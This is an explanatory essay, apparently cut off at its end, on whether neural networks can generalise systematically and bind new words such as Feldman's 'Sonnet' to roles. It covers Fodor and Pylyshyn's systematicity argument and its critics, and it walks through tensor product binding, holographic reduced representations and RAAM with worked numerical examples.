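# Systematic generalisation in neural language models and the binding of new words to learned roles

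## New words, roles and fixed connections

In a 2013 review of how brains combine separate pieces of information, Jerome Feldman, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, used a sentence saying that his granddaughter Sonnet is brilliant as an example. A listener who hears it can immediately answer the question "who is brilliant?", even if they have never heard of Sonnet before. Two of Feldman's critics, van der Velde and de Kamps, posed that question in *The necessity of connection structures in neural models of variable binding* (2015).

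Systematic generalisation is the ability to deal correctly with new arrangements of familiar parts, or with new parts in familiar arrangements. Speakers do this constantly. Someone who has just learned a name can use it as the subject or object of a sentence, or as the owner of something, without practising any of these uses. Researchers have disputed whether artificial neural networks can do the same since 1988, when Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that nothing in the design of such networks guarantees it. Feldman had a narrower doubt. He thought that a model relying on connections already in place could not handle a name like Sonnet. Networks have since become very good at language, mathematics and computer code, and McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) begin *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* by asking how systems that store everything as lists of numbers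 can do so well in domains that seem to require structured symbols.

### Units, weights and activations

A connectionist network, or neural network, is a system of simple units joined by connections. Each unit holds a number, its activation, and each connection has a weight, which sets how strongly one unit raises or lowers the activation of the next. A unit computes its activation by multiplying each incoming activation by the weight of its connection, adding the products, and passing the sum through a fixed function. With incoming activations of 2 and 0.4, and weights of 0.5 and −1, the sum is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. The network's input is a pattern of activation over some units, and its output is a pattern over others. Such a pattern, written as a list of numbers, is a vector.

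Training sets the weights. A procedure gives the network an example, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over thousands or billions of examples, so weights change slowly over many inputs, while activations change completely with each one. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (2021) notes that in a standard network, the weights stop changing once training ends. The trained network therefore can't form new connections while it processes a sentence, and can only handle Sonnet through its activations.

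Brains may face much the same restriction over short periods. Stewart and Eliasmith argue in *Compositionality and Biologically Plausible Models* that adjusting the connections among many neurons takes longer than the few seconds a person takes to read a new sentence. But the split into fast activations and slow weights is partly an engineering convention. In *Using Fast Weights to Attend to the Recent Past*, Ba, Hinton and colleagues (2016) saw no good reason for it, since real synapses change at many speeds. They proposed "fast weights" that change more slowly than activations but much faster than ordinary weights, so they can hold a temporary memory. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) describes a related design in which one network, the slow net, computes changes to the weights of another, the fast net, as the input comes in. Christoph von der Malsburg had proposed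 rapidly changing connections for binding in 1981. These designs loosen the restriction but do not remove it, because the slow net's own weights come from training and must produce a suitable change for a word that was not in the training data.

A token is a piece of text that a language model processes as a single item. A common word is usually one token, while a rare name is split into several. The model's designers fix the list of possible tokens before training, and the model can only process later text as tokens from that list. An embedding is the vector that the model looks up for a token and uses as input. Training adjusts embeddings along with the other weights, so the embedding of a token that never occurred in the training text contains no information about how people use that token.

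### Roles, fillers and binding

"John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" contain the same words. If a network has one unit for each word and switches on the units for the words it has read, both sentences switch on the same three units, so the rest of the network receives no information about who loves whom.

Replacing single units with vectors does not help if the network only adds them, because addition ignores order. If John is [1, 0], loves is [3, 1] and Mary is [0, 2], the sum is [4, 3] for both "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John". McCoy and colleagues use the example of cats chasing dogs and dogs chasing cats, and the same problem occurs with 4 − 7 and 7 − 4. O'Reilly and Busby, in *Generalizable Relational Binding from Coarse-coded Distributed Representations*, describe a similar problem in vision, for a viewer whose brain registers colour in one set of neurons and shape in another.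 A red triangle beside a blue square activates the neurons for red, blue, triangle and square, and so does a blue triangle beside a red square.

The sum leaves out the pairing of roles with fillers. A role is a place in a structure, such as lover or beloved, giver or recipient, and a filler is the word or thing that occupies it. Binding is marking which filler occupies which role in a given sentence, and the "binding problem" is how a network or a brain does this. In Feldman's sentence, the network has to bind Sonnet to the role of the one who is brilliant. Answering "who is brilliant?" requires finding the filler from the role.

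The input includes word order, but word order alone does not determine a word's role. In "Mary is loved by John", Mary comes first but is the one who is loved. The network has to infer the role from the order and the small grammatical words, and then keep the result in some form until it is needed to answer a question.

### A unit for every combination

One solution is to give every pairing of a word and a role its own unit, such as one for John-as-lover and another for John-as-beloved. Different units then represent the two sentences about John and Mary. A small language with 1,000 nouns and 100 verbs, where each verb has three roles (as "give" has a giver, a recipient and a gift), needs 1,000 × 3 × 100 = 300,000 units for the pairings, which is large but not absurd.

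However, pairings are not enough when the network has to represent two statements at once. "John loves Mary and Bill loves Anna" switches on the units for two lovers and two beloveds, and "John loves Anna and Bill loves Mary" switches on the same four units. To tell these apart by the same method, the network needs a unit for each whole statement. The little language has 100 × 1,000 × 1,000 × 1,000 statements, or 100 billion. Stewart and Eliasmith give the same round figure for the number of neurons in the human brain.

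They did a similar calculation for an actual proposal, the LISA model of the psychologists John Hummel and Keith Holyoak, in which separate groups of neurons represent word-role pairs and complete propositions. With 4,000 nouns and 2,000 verbs with two roles each, LISA would need 16 million groups for the pairs and 32 billion for the propositions. A verb like "knows", which can take a proposition as its object, would require another 32 billion. This vocabulary is small compared with the estimates they cite for English speakers, which range from about 40,000 to 100,000 words.

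In *Psycholinguistics*, the psychologist George Miller estimated that if a speaker is interrupted at a random moment, about ten words on average could come next and keep the sentence grammatical and meaningful. Ten choices at each of twenty places gives 10²⁰ sentences of twenty words, whereas a speaker knows only 10,000 to 100,000 words. Including shorter sentences adds only about a ninth, so the figure also works for sentences of up to twenty words, which is how van der Velde and de Kamps use it. Someone who had heard one such sentence every second since the Big Bang would have heard fewer than one in a hundred of them. Miller thought it inconceivable that a listener stores a separate representation of each sentence in advance. His figure of ten is a guess, but the conclusion barely depends on it, because even five continuations per word would give about 95 trillion sentences, roughly a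 thousand times the number of neurons in a human brain.

Miller also concluded that, clichés aside, every sentence reaches the listener as a new combination. That is too strong for ordinary talk. Ring (2025), in *Are most sentences unique?*, counted exact repeats in several large collections of English, ignoring capitals and punctuation. Duplicates made up 12.5% of the six million sentences in the British National Corpus, a broad sample of speech and writing from the early 1990s, and 55.8% of the sentences in transcripts of North American children and the adults around them. These results don't contradict Miller's calculation, which was for sentences of twenty words, because Ring counted sentences of every length. But a system that relied on stored sentences would handle more of the talk with small children than one would expect from Miller's figure, though it would fail on the other 44%.

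Using a separate unit for each name in each role causes problems beyond the number of units required. A unit for John-as-lover shares nothing with a unit for Mary-as-lover, so training one does not help the other. A new name has no such units. Even with unlimited spare units, each would need suitable connections to the rest of the network, and if the connection structure is fixed, those connections must exist before the name appears.

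O'Reilly and Busby accept the arithmetic but reject the assumption that each combination needs its own unit. Their simplest illustration has three colours and three shapes, with one unit for each. These six units cannot distinguish a red square and green circle from a red circle and green square. They add a seventh unit that responds to several chosen combinations, including the second of these displays but not the first. If the combinations are chosen well, this unit separates all nine pairs of displays that the original six cannot distinguish. No unit stands for any particular combination, because each is represented by the pattern across all seven units, which is called a distributed representation.

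They then showed a network two objects on a four-by-four grid and trained it to answer what was at a given location, where a given object was, and how that object lay relative to the other. There were 62,400 possible displays, and the network handled them with 200 units in its hidden layer, the layer between input and output. On familiar objects in locations where it had not seen them, it was right about 95% of the time after training on about a quarter of the displays, and about 80% of the time after training on a tenth. It also coped with two objects left out of training entirely, though its error rate on them never fell below about 15%.

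That is a fair answer to the claim that combinations must use up units one by one, but a weaker one to the problem of Sonnet. Every object in the experiment consisted of two features out of the same eight, so the two "new" objects were new pairs of features that the network had already met in other objects. The experiment did not test whether the network could place an object whose features it had never seen. The network also needed thousands of training displays to score well, in a world far smaller than a language.

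### Three degrees of novelty

"New" has meant several things so far, and much of the disagreement about neural networks comes from running them together.

The mildest case is a new combination of known words. For example, a network trained on sentences about dentists thanking people and people thanking violinists is then given "the dentist thanked the violinist". The sentence is new, but each word has already appeared in its role. Nearly all of Miller's 10²⁰ sentences are new to a given listener in this way.

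Handling a known word in a new role requires more of a network. *COGS* (2020), a test of whether networks can work out the meanings of sentences, includes nouns that appear only as subjects in the training sentences and then as objects in the test sentences, sometimes inside an embedded clause. If "hedgehog" is such a noun, the network has a trained representation of the word but has seen no example in which a hedgehog is acted on. Children can make this kind of generalisation by the age of 20 months.

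The network has no trained representation of a new word, such as "wug" in "The wug is brilliant". The psychologist Jean Berko made up "wug" in the 1950s for experiments with children. Van der Velde and de Kamps point out that Miller's count excludes sentences like this because it is based on a fixed vocabulary. They use the term "extended Miller set" for a set that also covers new words.

Success on one kind of new combination does not guarantee success on another, let alone on a new word. An earlier experiment by Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni required networks to learn the meaning of new words quickly. In *Rearranging the Familiar*, Loula, Baroni and Lake (2018) removed that requirement and asked networks only to recombine well-trained words in commands that they had to turn into actions. The networks did well on "jump around right" after many examples of other verbs followed by "around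 right". They failed when they had to work out "around right" from "around" and "right", even though every word was familiar.

Language models are also hard to test because they have already been trained on enormous amounts of text. A noun that appears only as a subject in the test's own training sentences may have been an object many thousands of times in this pretraining data. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) reports that pretrained models scored lower when the researchers replaced words in several tests with meaningless strings of similar length. Part of the models' original success may therefore have come from having seen the words before. But the lower scores do not prove that the models cannot bind words to roles. A model might be able to attach fillers to roles and still fail because it has no usable vector for the filler.

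So how new a word is depends on everything the network has trained on, and can be hard to establish for a language model. A made-up string usually breaks into tokens that appeared in other words in its training data. In Feldman's example, "sonnet" is also an ordinary English word for a kind of poem. A listener may never have heard of the granddaughter, but a language model has almost certainly trained on the word, so for the model the case is closer to a known word in a new role.

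## Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument from systematicity

By the mid-1980s, many psychologists and philosophers saw connectionist networks as a new theory of the mind that did not need stored symbols and rules. Fodor and Pylyshyn disputed this in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They argued that people's abilities to think and to understand language come in related groups, and that a system of structured symbols explains why. They thought a network could explain this only by serving as the hardware for such a system.

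Fodor, a philosopher, and Pylyshyn, a psychologist, accepted that the brain is a network of neurons. Their question was about its representations, the internal states that stand for things in the world, which both sides of the debate agreed exist. They compared the brain with the VAX, a common computer of the time. A VAX is physically a network of elements that pass signals to each other and switch when the signals are strong enough, yet it stores and manipulates symbols. A brain could likewise be a physical network that thinks by manipulating symbols.

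### Symbols with parts

In a classical architecture, complex representations contain simpler ones as parts, and the meaning of the whole depends on the meanings of the parts and their arrangement. The system's operations also depend on that arrangement. Fodor called such a system in the mind the language of thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* gives the example of a mental word for whales and another for mammals, which combine into a mental sentence meaning that whales are mammals.

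Fodor and Pylyshyn contrasted two simple machines that both infer A from "A and B". The classical machine writes expressions on a tape, and whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears, it writes P. This rule works for any P and Q, so the machine can derive "A or B or C" from "(A or B or C) and (D or E or F)".

The other machine is a network with a node labelled "A and B" that activates a node labelled "A", so the network draws the same inference. A node here is anything in the network that carries a meaning, whether one unit or a pattern over many. But no part of the "A and B" node stands for A. The labels are only for the human reader, and swapping them would not change how the network runs. To infer C from "C and D", the network would need another pair of nodes and another connection.

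### Four features of thought

The argument appeals to four features of human thought. The oldest is productivity, the apparent ability of a finite brain to produce and understand an unlimited number of sentences. Nobody does so in practice, but people manage longer and harder sentences when they have more time or a pencil and paper, which suggests that they are limited by memory and attention rather than by their knowledge of the language. An engineer can give a classical machine more memory without changing its program, but adding units to a network changes its connections and therefore what it computes.

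Two leading connectionists, David Rumelhart and James McClelland, doubted that people have this unlimited ability. They pointed out that hardly anyone can follow "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn answered with the nursery rhyme about the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat, which also puts clauses inside clauses and is easy to follow. They then set the argument from productivity aside, because a connectionist could refuse to treat human ability as unlimited.

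Systematicity requires no such idealisation. It is the fact that the ability to understand some sentences comes with the ability to understand others built from the same parts. Someone who learned English by memorising a phrase book might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat, but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. But any native speaker who can say "John loves the girl" can also say "the girl loves John".

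Grammar explains this. If "John" and "the girl" are both noun phrases, and a noun phrase, a transitive verb and another noun phrase make a sentence, then both sentences follow, along with "John loves John" and "the girl loves the girl". If each sentence were an unanalysed whole, someone could understand one without the other, just as someone could understand "rabbit" without understanding "tree". Fodor and Pylyshyn then extended the argument to thoughts. Nobody can think that John loves the girl without being able to think that the girl loves John, so the mental representations of the two thoughts must also have the same parts. They called a mind without systematicity "punctate". Such a mind might, for example, be capable of seventy-four unrelated thoughts and no others.

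Fodor and Pylyshyn expected animal thought to be systematic too. They thought it would be strange if an animal could learn to choose the picture in which a square is larger than a triangle but could never learn to choose the one in which the triangle is larger. They offered no experiment on this point and described their view as a bet.

Compositionality explains why systematically related sentences have related meanings. A word makes roughly the same contribution to every sentence it appears in, apart from idioms such as "kicked the bucket". Reasoning depends on this consistency. From "turtles are slower than rabbits" and "rabbits are slower than Ferraris", we can infer that turtles are slower than Ferraris only if "slower than" means the same thing each time. The connectionist Paul Smolensky had suggested that a network's representation of coffee would vary with the context, with only a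 family resemblance between the versions. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that nobody had found a notion of resemblance that would keep such inferences valid.

The last feature of thought that Fodor and Pylyshyn discussed was inferential coherence. Someone who can infer that John went to the store from "John and Mary went to the store" can also infer it from "John and Mary and Susan went to the store". A classical machine uses one rule for both inferences. A network of the kind they described uses separate nodes, so its designer could include one inference and leave out the other. Such a network could draw this kind of inference from premises with three or five parts but not four.

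Fodor and Pylyshyn acknowledged that these arguments are much the same. A system that builds its representations from shared parts will not have gaps unless they are specially built in, whereas a list of separate nodes can have gaps anywhere. They also anticipated the reply that connectionists could adopt a policy of including a node for "the girl loves John" in every network with a node for "John loves the girl". The policy would produce systematic networks, but it would not explain why nature produces only systematic minds. They said that a classical architecture was the only mechanism known to ensure this.

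### The dilemma

Fodor and Pylyshyn saw four options for connectionists. The first was to keep unstructured representations and accept the failure to explain systematicity. The second was to adopt structured representations but let only learned associations operate on them, which would not help because associations are not sensitive to structure. The third was to limit networks to tasks such as drawing statistical inferences, which Fodor and Pylyshyn thought were a small part of thinking. The fourth was to treat networks as implementations, meaning the machinery on which a classical system runs.

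The philosopher Brian McLaughlin, who had worked with Fodor on a follow-up, later put the challenge as a dilemma in *Systematicity redux* (2009). He wrote that connectionism is not an adequate theory of how the mind is organised if it cannot explain systematicity, and is not an alternative to a language of thought if it explains systematicity by implementing one.

Fodor and Pylyshyn did not object in principle to treating networks as implementations of a symbolic system. They thought this role would disappoint most connectionists, because psychologists might learn as little about thinking from a theory of implementation as they do from biochemistry.

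### A language of four sentences

*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) defends the argument using a language with only four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. If a is John, b is Mary and R is "loves", these cover every way the two can love themselves or each other. A mind could handle this language perfectly with a lookup table that lists each sentence with its meaning, and for such a small language the table is probably the most efficient method.

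Suppose that every mind that speaks the language understands all four sentences, aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A table of sentences does not explain this, because it could hold any of the sixteen possible lists of these sentences, counting the empty one. A grammar whose only rule is that a name, then R, then a name makes a sentence allows just four of those lists: no sentences if there are no names, aRa if the only name is a, bRb if the only name is b, and all four sentences if both names are present. A mind with this grammar that understands aRb must have both names, so it also understands bRa.

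The example separates three things that researchers often run together:

- Systematic behaviour is giving the right response to every sentence. The complete table does this.
- Systematic representation is having internal states in which the same parts recur in different arrangements. The table lacks this, and a mind that stores a, b and R separately and combines them has it.
- An explanation of systematicity gives a reason why minds of a certain kind always have all four sentences. One mind with suitable representations does not supply this, because similar minds might have developed without them.

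The table works only because it contains every sentence. Without an entry for bRb, it would have no answer for bRb. Tests of neural networks therefore hold some sentences back during training, but success on them can still mislead. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (Vegner, de Souza and colleagues, 2025) compares the problem with a test that psychologists give to animals. The animal sees two identical shapes and has to pick another identical pair, which seems to require an idea of sameness. Some animals succeed simply by responding to how varied the set is.

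Failure is ambiguous too, because a network may have systematic representations in one part while another part prevents it from using them. Similarly, small children who are distracted or not interested sometimes fail tests of abilities they have. Vegner and colleagues conclude that researchers have to examine a network's internal representations as well as its answers. They also point out that many papers that claim to address Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge test only behaviour.

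The two recent papers differ on what would meet the challenge. Vegner and colleagues would accept a network that lacks systematic representations but behaves systematically on a sound test. Goodale and Mascarenhas also want to know why minds of that kind are always systematic. Their demand is closer to the 1988 argument, in which Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed that a network could be systematic and asked what would make it so.

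### Does the argument prove too much?

The philosopher David Chalmers thought that the argument must contain a mistake, because it would rule out networks that everyone agrees are possible. A network can implement a Turing machine (the standard abstract model of a computer), at least one with a finite tape, and a Turing machine can process structured symbols. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted this, but Chalmers (1993) argued in *Connectionism and compositionality* that nothing in their main argument exempts such networks. He compared Fodor and Pylyshyn to a scientist who claims to prove that life is impossible on any planet and then, when reminded of the Earth, says that she meant only the other planets.

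Chalmers traced the mistake to Fodor and Pylyshyn's treatment of distributed representations, in which each concept is a pattern over many units. Their main examples give each concept a single unit, and they asserted that spreading it over several would change nothing relevant. Chalmers disagreed because a distributed network can represent the same concept with different patterns or different units, depending on its place in the sentence. This variation, which is impossible when a concept is tied to one unit, lets the rest of the network distinguish John as lover from John as beloved.

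Defenders can reply that the exemption is in the 1988 paper. Fodor and Pylyshyn wrote that a network can have structured representations if someone uses it to implement a Turing machine. Meanings then belong to the expressions on the simulated tape, which have parts, so an argument about nodes without parts does not apply. This reply answers the charge of inconsistency but limits the argument to networks whose representations lack structure, and leaves open whether a network could have non-classical structure. Chalmers considered a broader reading, on which a system can be compositional only if its representations literally contain their parts, and objected that this reading assumes what Fodor and Pylyshyn needed to prove.

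Chalmers also ran an experiment. One network learned to compress sentences such as "John loves Michael" and "Michael is loved by John" into patterns over 13 units. With five possible words in each position, there were 125 active sentences and 125 passive ones. A second network learned to turn the pattern for an active sentence into the pattern for its passive version. After training on 75 pairs, it got all 50 remaining sentences right, and a network trained to turn passive sentences into active ones did equally well. The second network never unpacked a sentence into its words, as a classical program would, so Chalmers concluded that it was not implementing a classical method.

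The result counts against the claim that a system can use structure only when the parts are explicitly present. It is weaker evidence of generalisation, because the compressing network had already trained on all 250 sentences, and the second network, trained on 75 randomly chosen pairs, had almost certainly met every word in every position. The test therefore involved only the mildest kind of novelty, new combinations of known words.

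Fodor and McLaughlin had already given a different answer in 1990, in response to Smolensky's proposal to bind roles to fillers by multiplying vectors. They said that connectionists had to explain why minds must be systematic, not just show that a network can be. They observed that the same architecture could be wired to represent aRb if and only if it could represent the last of the Mohicans. Chalmers replied that a human brain with slightly different wiring might not be systematic either, and nobody takes this to show that human systematicity is an accident. He argued that the relevant question is whether a system that develops under a normal range of conditions reliably becomes systematic, and conceded that connectionists had no account of development that would show this. Training is the counterpart of development in an artificial network, so researchers can now investigate this part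 of the dispute by training many networks on different data.

Chalmers also questioned how much connectionists would concede by accepting the implementation side of the dilemma. He imagined two behaviourists telling the founders of cognitive psychology that, because conditioning is real, their theories must either ignore it or merely implement behaviourism. Both arguments wrongly treat one feature of the mind as the whole of it. Perception, memory and motor control rely much less on compositionality, so a connectionist theory could implement a classical system for sentences without being a classical theory of the whole mind.

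### Is a classical system the best explanation?

The case for a classical architecture is an inference to the best explanation: minds are systematic, a classical architecture would explain this better than anything else, so minds probably have one. Antony (1991), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn on connectionism*, considered this inference invalid. He also thought that their case for the incompatibility of classical and connectionist approaches begged the question, though he accepted that connectionists faced a real empirical challenge to explain systematicity. The inference depends heavily on a lack of rival explanations. Fodor and Pylyshyn remarked that there seemed to be none, which was reasonable in 1988 but could stop being true as soon as someone proposed one.

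The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa argued in *The Systematicity Arguments* that connectionist and classical explanations of systematicity both fail the same standard. A good explanation, he held, should make systematicity follow without an extra assumption chosen to produce it. He took this standard from the history of astronomy. Seen from the Earth, planets sometimes appear to reverse direction. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre could reproduce this by adding suitable extra circles, but it follows automatically if the Earth and the other planets all circle the Sun.

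For example, suppose the grammar of the four-sentence language is changed to have two classes of name, one for the position before R and one for the position after it. If a is the only member of the first class and b the only member of the second, the grammar produces only aRb. This system is classical, because it has structured symbols and rules, but it is also punctate. To exclude it, a defender has to add that both positions take the same names, which is close to assuming the systematicity that needed explaining.

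Goodale and Mascarenhas answer that classical systems are systematic "by default". A grammar with two classes of name is more complicated than a grammar with one, so a theorist needs a reason to propose two. Aizawa, in *Some theoretical and empirical background to Fodor's systematicity arguments*, likewise says that Fodor's arguments depend on simplicity and on avoiding ad hoc assumptions. Phillips and Wilson were less satisfied with an argument from defaults, and used category theory, the mathematics of structures and the mappings between them, to try to identify which symbolic theories have to be systematic.

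The answer from simplicity has some force, and more as a language grows. A table needs four entries for two names and a million for 1,000 names, while the grammar needs only a list of the names and one rule. But natural languages do sometimes use the more complicated option, a grammar with separate classes of words for different positions. English, for example, puts "he" before the verb and "him" after it. A network with too few units to store a million sentences separately may also do better by reusing parts, as a classical system does, although whether training finds that solution is an empirical question. The argument therefore supports the claim that a classical system explains systematicity better than a list of unstructured nodes does, but it does not show that a classical system explains it better than every possible network.

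### How systematic is human thought?

McLaughlin reports that some philosophers denied the argument's premise that thought is systematic, while others said they could not understand it. The claim does need limits, because not every rearrangement makes sense. Anyone can understand "the journey took two hours", but that doesn't bring with it the ability to think "two hours took the journey". The natural reply is that only phrases of the same type are interchangeable, and "two hours" and "the journey" differ in type here. This reply risks becoming circular if the only evidence that two phrases share a type is that speakers can swap them.

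Fodor and Pylyshyn admitted that it is uncertain exactly how systematic natural languages are. They treated idioms as exceptions, and argued that some apparent shifts in a word's meaning are really ambiguity, as with "chicken", which can mean the animal or the food. Goodale and Mascarenhas add that someone might respond oddly to a sentence about Bill because of a bad experience with a person of that name, which would not show that they could not understand it. McLaughlin's defence is to spell out systematicity in enough detail to make it clear that thought is systematic.

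The argument does not need perfect systematicity, since large groups of related abilities would still require an explanation. But if people's abilities have real gaps that memory and attention do not explain, a system that learns to be mostly systematic could fit those abilities better than one that is systematic by default.

### Words that the system does not yet have

All of these exchanges concern rearranging constituents that a mind already has. Fodor and Pylyshyn said that systematicity is a property of the mastery of a language's syntax, "not of its lexicon". They accepted that the phrase-book model fits vocabulary, because a person can learn "cat" without learning "deciduous conifer".

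Fodor and Pylyshyn came closest to discussing new words in a remark about "good". A good book answers to people's interest in books, and a good rest answers to their interest in rests. It follows that a good flurg answers to the relevant interest in flurgs, and someone can know this without knowing what a flurg is. This is an advantage of structured representations, but the person must already have taken "flurg" to be a noun and have something in the mind that stands for it.

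If the four-sentence language acquires a third name, c, a classical system needs only one new entry in its list of names to form the five new sentences, for a total of nine, whereas a lookup table needs five new entries. The classical system has this advantage only after it has a symbol for c and has classed it as a name. A conventional computer can create a symbol by writing to unused memory, and Fodor and Pylyshyn's classical machine could do the same with its tape. A network with a fixed connection structure has to represent a new name, such as "Sonnet", with the units and connections it already has, and the argument from systematicity does not address whether it can.

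## Binding words to roles by vector arithmetic

A network can mark the role of an unfamiliar name without new units or connections if it combines words with roles by multiplication. Smolensky (1990) set out the best-known scheme of this kind in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*. The scheme, which began as a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn, represents both words and roles as vectors. To represent a sentence, the network multiplies each word's vector by its role's vector and adds the results.

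### Multiplying words by roles

The tensor product of two vectors is a grid that contains every number in the first multiplied by every number in the second. With the filler f as a column and the role r as a row, rᵀ, the grid is the matrix f rᵀ. A sentence with several fillers has the matrix

S = f₁r₁ᵀ + f₂r₂ᵀ + …

Multiplying S by a role vector returns the filler of that role if the role vectors are orthonormal, meaning that each has a dot product of 1 with itself and 0 with every other. The dot product of two vectors is found by multiplying the numbers in the same position and adding the results. With two roles, multiplying S by r₁ gives f₁ × 1 + f₂ × 0, which is f₁.

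Suppose that the agent role (the one who acts) has the vector (1, 0) and the patient role (the one acted on) has (0, 1). Mary is a known word with the vector (1, 0), and Sonnet is a new word with the vector (0.6, 0.8). Leaving the verb aside, "Sonnet thanked Mary" works out as follows:

| | Top row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet × agent | 0.6, 0 | 0.8, 0 |
| Mary × patient | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Sum (S) | 0.6, 1 | 0.8, 0 |

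Multiplying S by the agent vector shows who did the thanking. The top row gives 0.6 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 0.6, and the bottom row gives 0.8 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 0.8. The result, (0.6, 0.8), is Sonnet's vector. Multiplying S by the patient vector gives (1, 0), which is Mary's. "Mary thanked Sonnet" has a different matrix, with rows (1, 0.6) and (0, 0.8). Adding the two word vectors instead would give (1.6, 0.8) for both sentences.

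A network can do this with one set of units for the filler, another for the role, and a grid of binding units, one for each pair of a filler unit and a role unit. Each binding unit multiplies the activations of its pair. The example needs four binding units, and the same four work for Mary, Sonnet or any other word with a two-number vector. Adding Sonnet doesn't change any weights. Activations vary continuously, so a finite network of this kind can accept an unlimited number of different fillers.

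Smolensky's *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems* distinguishes a network's ability to make bindings from its ability to hold them. A network with one set of filler units and one set of role units makes one binding at a time, but its binding units can accumulate the results and hold many at once.

Role vectors may also overlap. If the patient vector were (0.6, 0.8), its dot product with the agent vector would be 0.6, and multiplying S by the agent vector would return Sonnet plus 0.6 of Mary. Multiplying by (1, −0.75) instead would return Sonnet alone, because that vector has a dot product of 1 with agent and 0 with patient. Smolensky proved that every role has such an "unbinding vector" as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. Exact recovery is therefore possible only if there are no more roles than role units. Beyond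 that limit, errors grow gradually. For randomly chosen role vectors, his formula implies that a network with 1,000 role units could hold about 40 bindings before the interference was as strong as the signal. This estimate is cautious because it ignores errors that cancel out.

Adding bindings together does not record which bindings belong to the same statement, so "John loves Mary and Bill loves Anna" has the same sum as "John loves Anna and Bill loves Mary". Smolensky described this confusion for pairs of letters and avoided it by making each letter's role depend on the neighbouring letter. In the same way, John could fill the role "lover of Mary", which is itself the tensor product of "lover" and "Mary". The two sums then differ, but each binding multiplies three vectors.

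### Where the new word's vector comes from

The example assigned Sonnet the vector (0.6, 0.8). In the most direct use of Smolensky's method, the modeller does this for every word, so the network receives vectors rather than symbols. A listener or reader has to get from a sound or a string of letters to a vector without a modeller's help.

Tensor products could provide a vector for any string of letters, including one that the network has never encountered, because a written word is also a structure, with letters as fillers and positions as roles. But that vector would encode only spelling. "Sonnet" would be close to "bonnet", which differs only in its first letter, and nothing in the vector would indicate that Sonnet is a person. A random vector would work equally well for binding and would be equally uninformative about meaning. The network also needs to work out from the rest of the sentence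 that Sonnet is the agent, because the multiplication only records a role that something else has already identified.

### Keeping the vectors short

Tensor products grow quickly. If words and roles have 500 numbers each, a binding has 250,000. Binding that structure to a role in a larger sentence takes 125 million numbers, and repeating the step takes 62.5 billion, more than half the number of neurons in a human brain. Smolensky acknowledged that the growth was "potentially prohibitive". The neuroscientist Chris Eliasmith, in the draft chapter *Biological cognition*, considers it the main reason that few modellers adopted the method.

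In the 1990s, Tony Plate proposed holographic reduced representations, which keep every vector the same length. They bind by an operation called circular convolution. This forms the same products as the tensor product but adds them in groups. For the vectors (a, b, c) and (x, y, z), there are nine products, and the result has three numbers:

(ax + bz + cy, ay + bx + cz, az + by + cx)

Binding two vectors of 500 numbers produces another vector of 500 numbers. The system can add several bindings to represent a clause, and bind that clause to a role in a longer sentence without a larger vector. To recover a filler, it convolves the sum with an approximate inverse of the role vector, which is the role vector with its numbers in a different order.

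The disadvantage is noise. Five hundred numbers cannot preserve everything in 250,000, so the recovered vector only resembles the original filler. The system has to "clean up" the result by comparing it with a stored list of known vectors and choosing the closest. As sentences become more deeply nested, the noise increases until the system makes mistakes. How soon this happens depends on the length of the vectors and the number of words the system must distinguish. Eliasmith regards this as a strength in a model of the mind, since people also make mistakes when a task overloads them.

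Clean-up is a problem for new words, however. Suppose the list contains Mary at (1, 0) and John at (0, 1), and the system recovers (0.55, 0.85), a slightly noisy version of Sonnet's vector, (0.6, 0.8). The closest vector on the list is John's, so the system would answer that John thanked Mary. To answer correctly, it would need to have added Sonnet to the list when the name first appeared, which requires a way to store a vector after a single hearing. A network that keeps the list in its weights would have to change them. Exact tensor products avoid the noise, but the system still has to turn Sonnet's vector back into the spoken or written name.

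### Learning the codes

Tensor products and circular convolution also need a designer to build the multiplication into the network. Smolensky noted that training could find good role vectors, but doubted in 1990 that the learning methods of the time could discover a whole scheme for representing sentences.

Jordan Pollack's recursive auto-associative memory, or RAAM, learns its codes instead. The version that Chalmers used had 39 input units, 13 hidden units and 39 output units. The input was three items of 13 numbers each, and training adjusted the weights until the output reproduced the input. Because the input had to pass through the 13 hidden units, their activations became a compressed code for all three items. The first half of the network then served as an encoder and the second half as a decoder.

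The code for three items is the same size as the code for a single word, so it can become an item in a larger structure. For example, the network can encode "Michael is loved by John" by compressing "is loved" and "by John" separately, each with an empty third slot, and then compressing the two resulting codes together with "Michael". The decoder reverses these steps to recover the words.

This RAAM was the compressing network in Chalmers's experiment on active and passive sentences. The second network had 13 units in each of its three layers and correctly converted all 50 held-back active sentences to the passive. Chalmers held those sentences back to rule out the possibility that the network had merely memorised a table. He did not present this as a model of human learning, because people can learn to form the passive without hearing more than half of all the possible sentences.

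The RAAM generalised less well. *Distributed representations for extended syntactic transformation* reports that Chalmers's RAAM had only a limited ability to encode new sentences when he trained it on a random sample. The paper attributes this to his choice of codes for the words rather than the design of the RAAM, and reports perfect generalisation on his sentences with a different choice. Chalmers gave each word its own input unit, so a sixth name would have activated a unit that was never active in training. A tensor product network treats a new vector exactly as it treats an old one, because the multiplication does not depend on experience with particular words. When the codes are learned, nobody has to design them, but new vectors are no longer guaranteed the same treatment as old ones.

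### Are the words still there?

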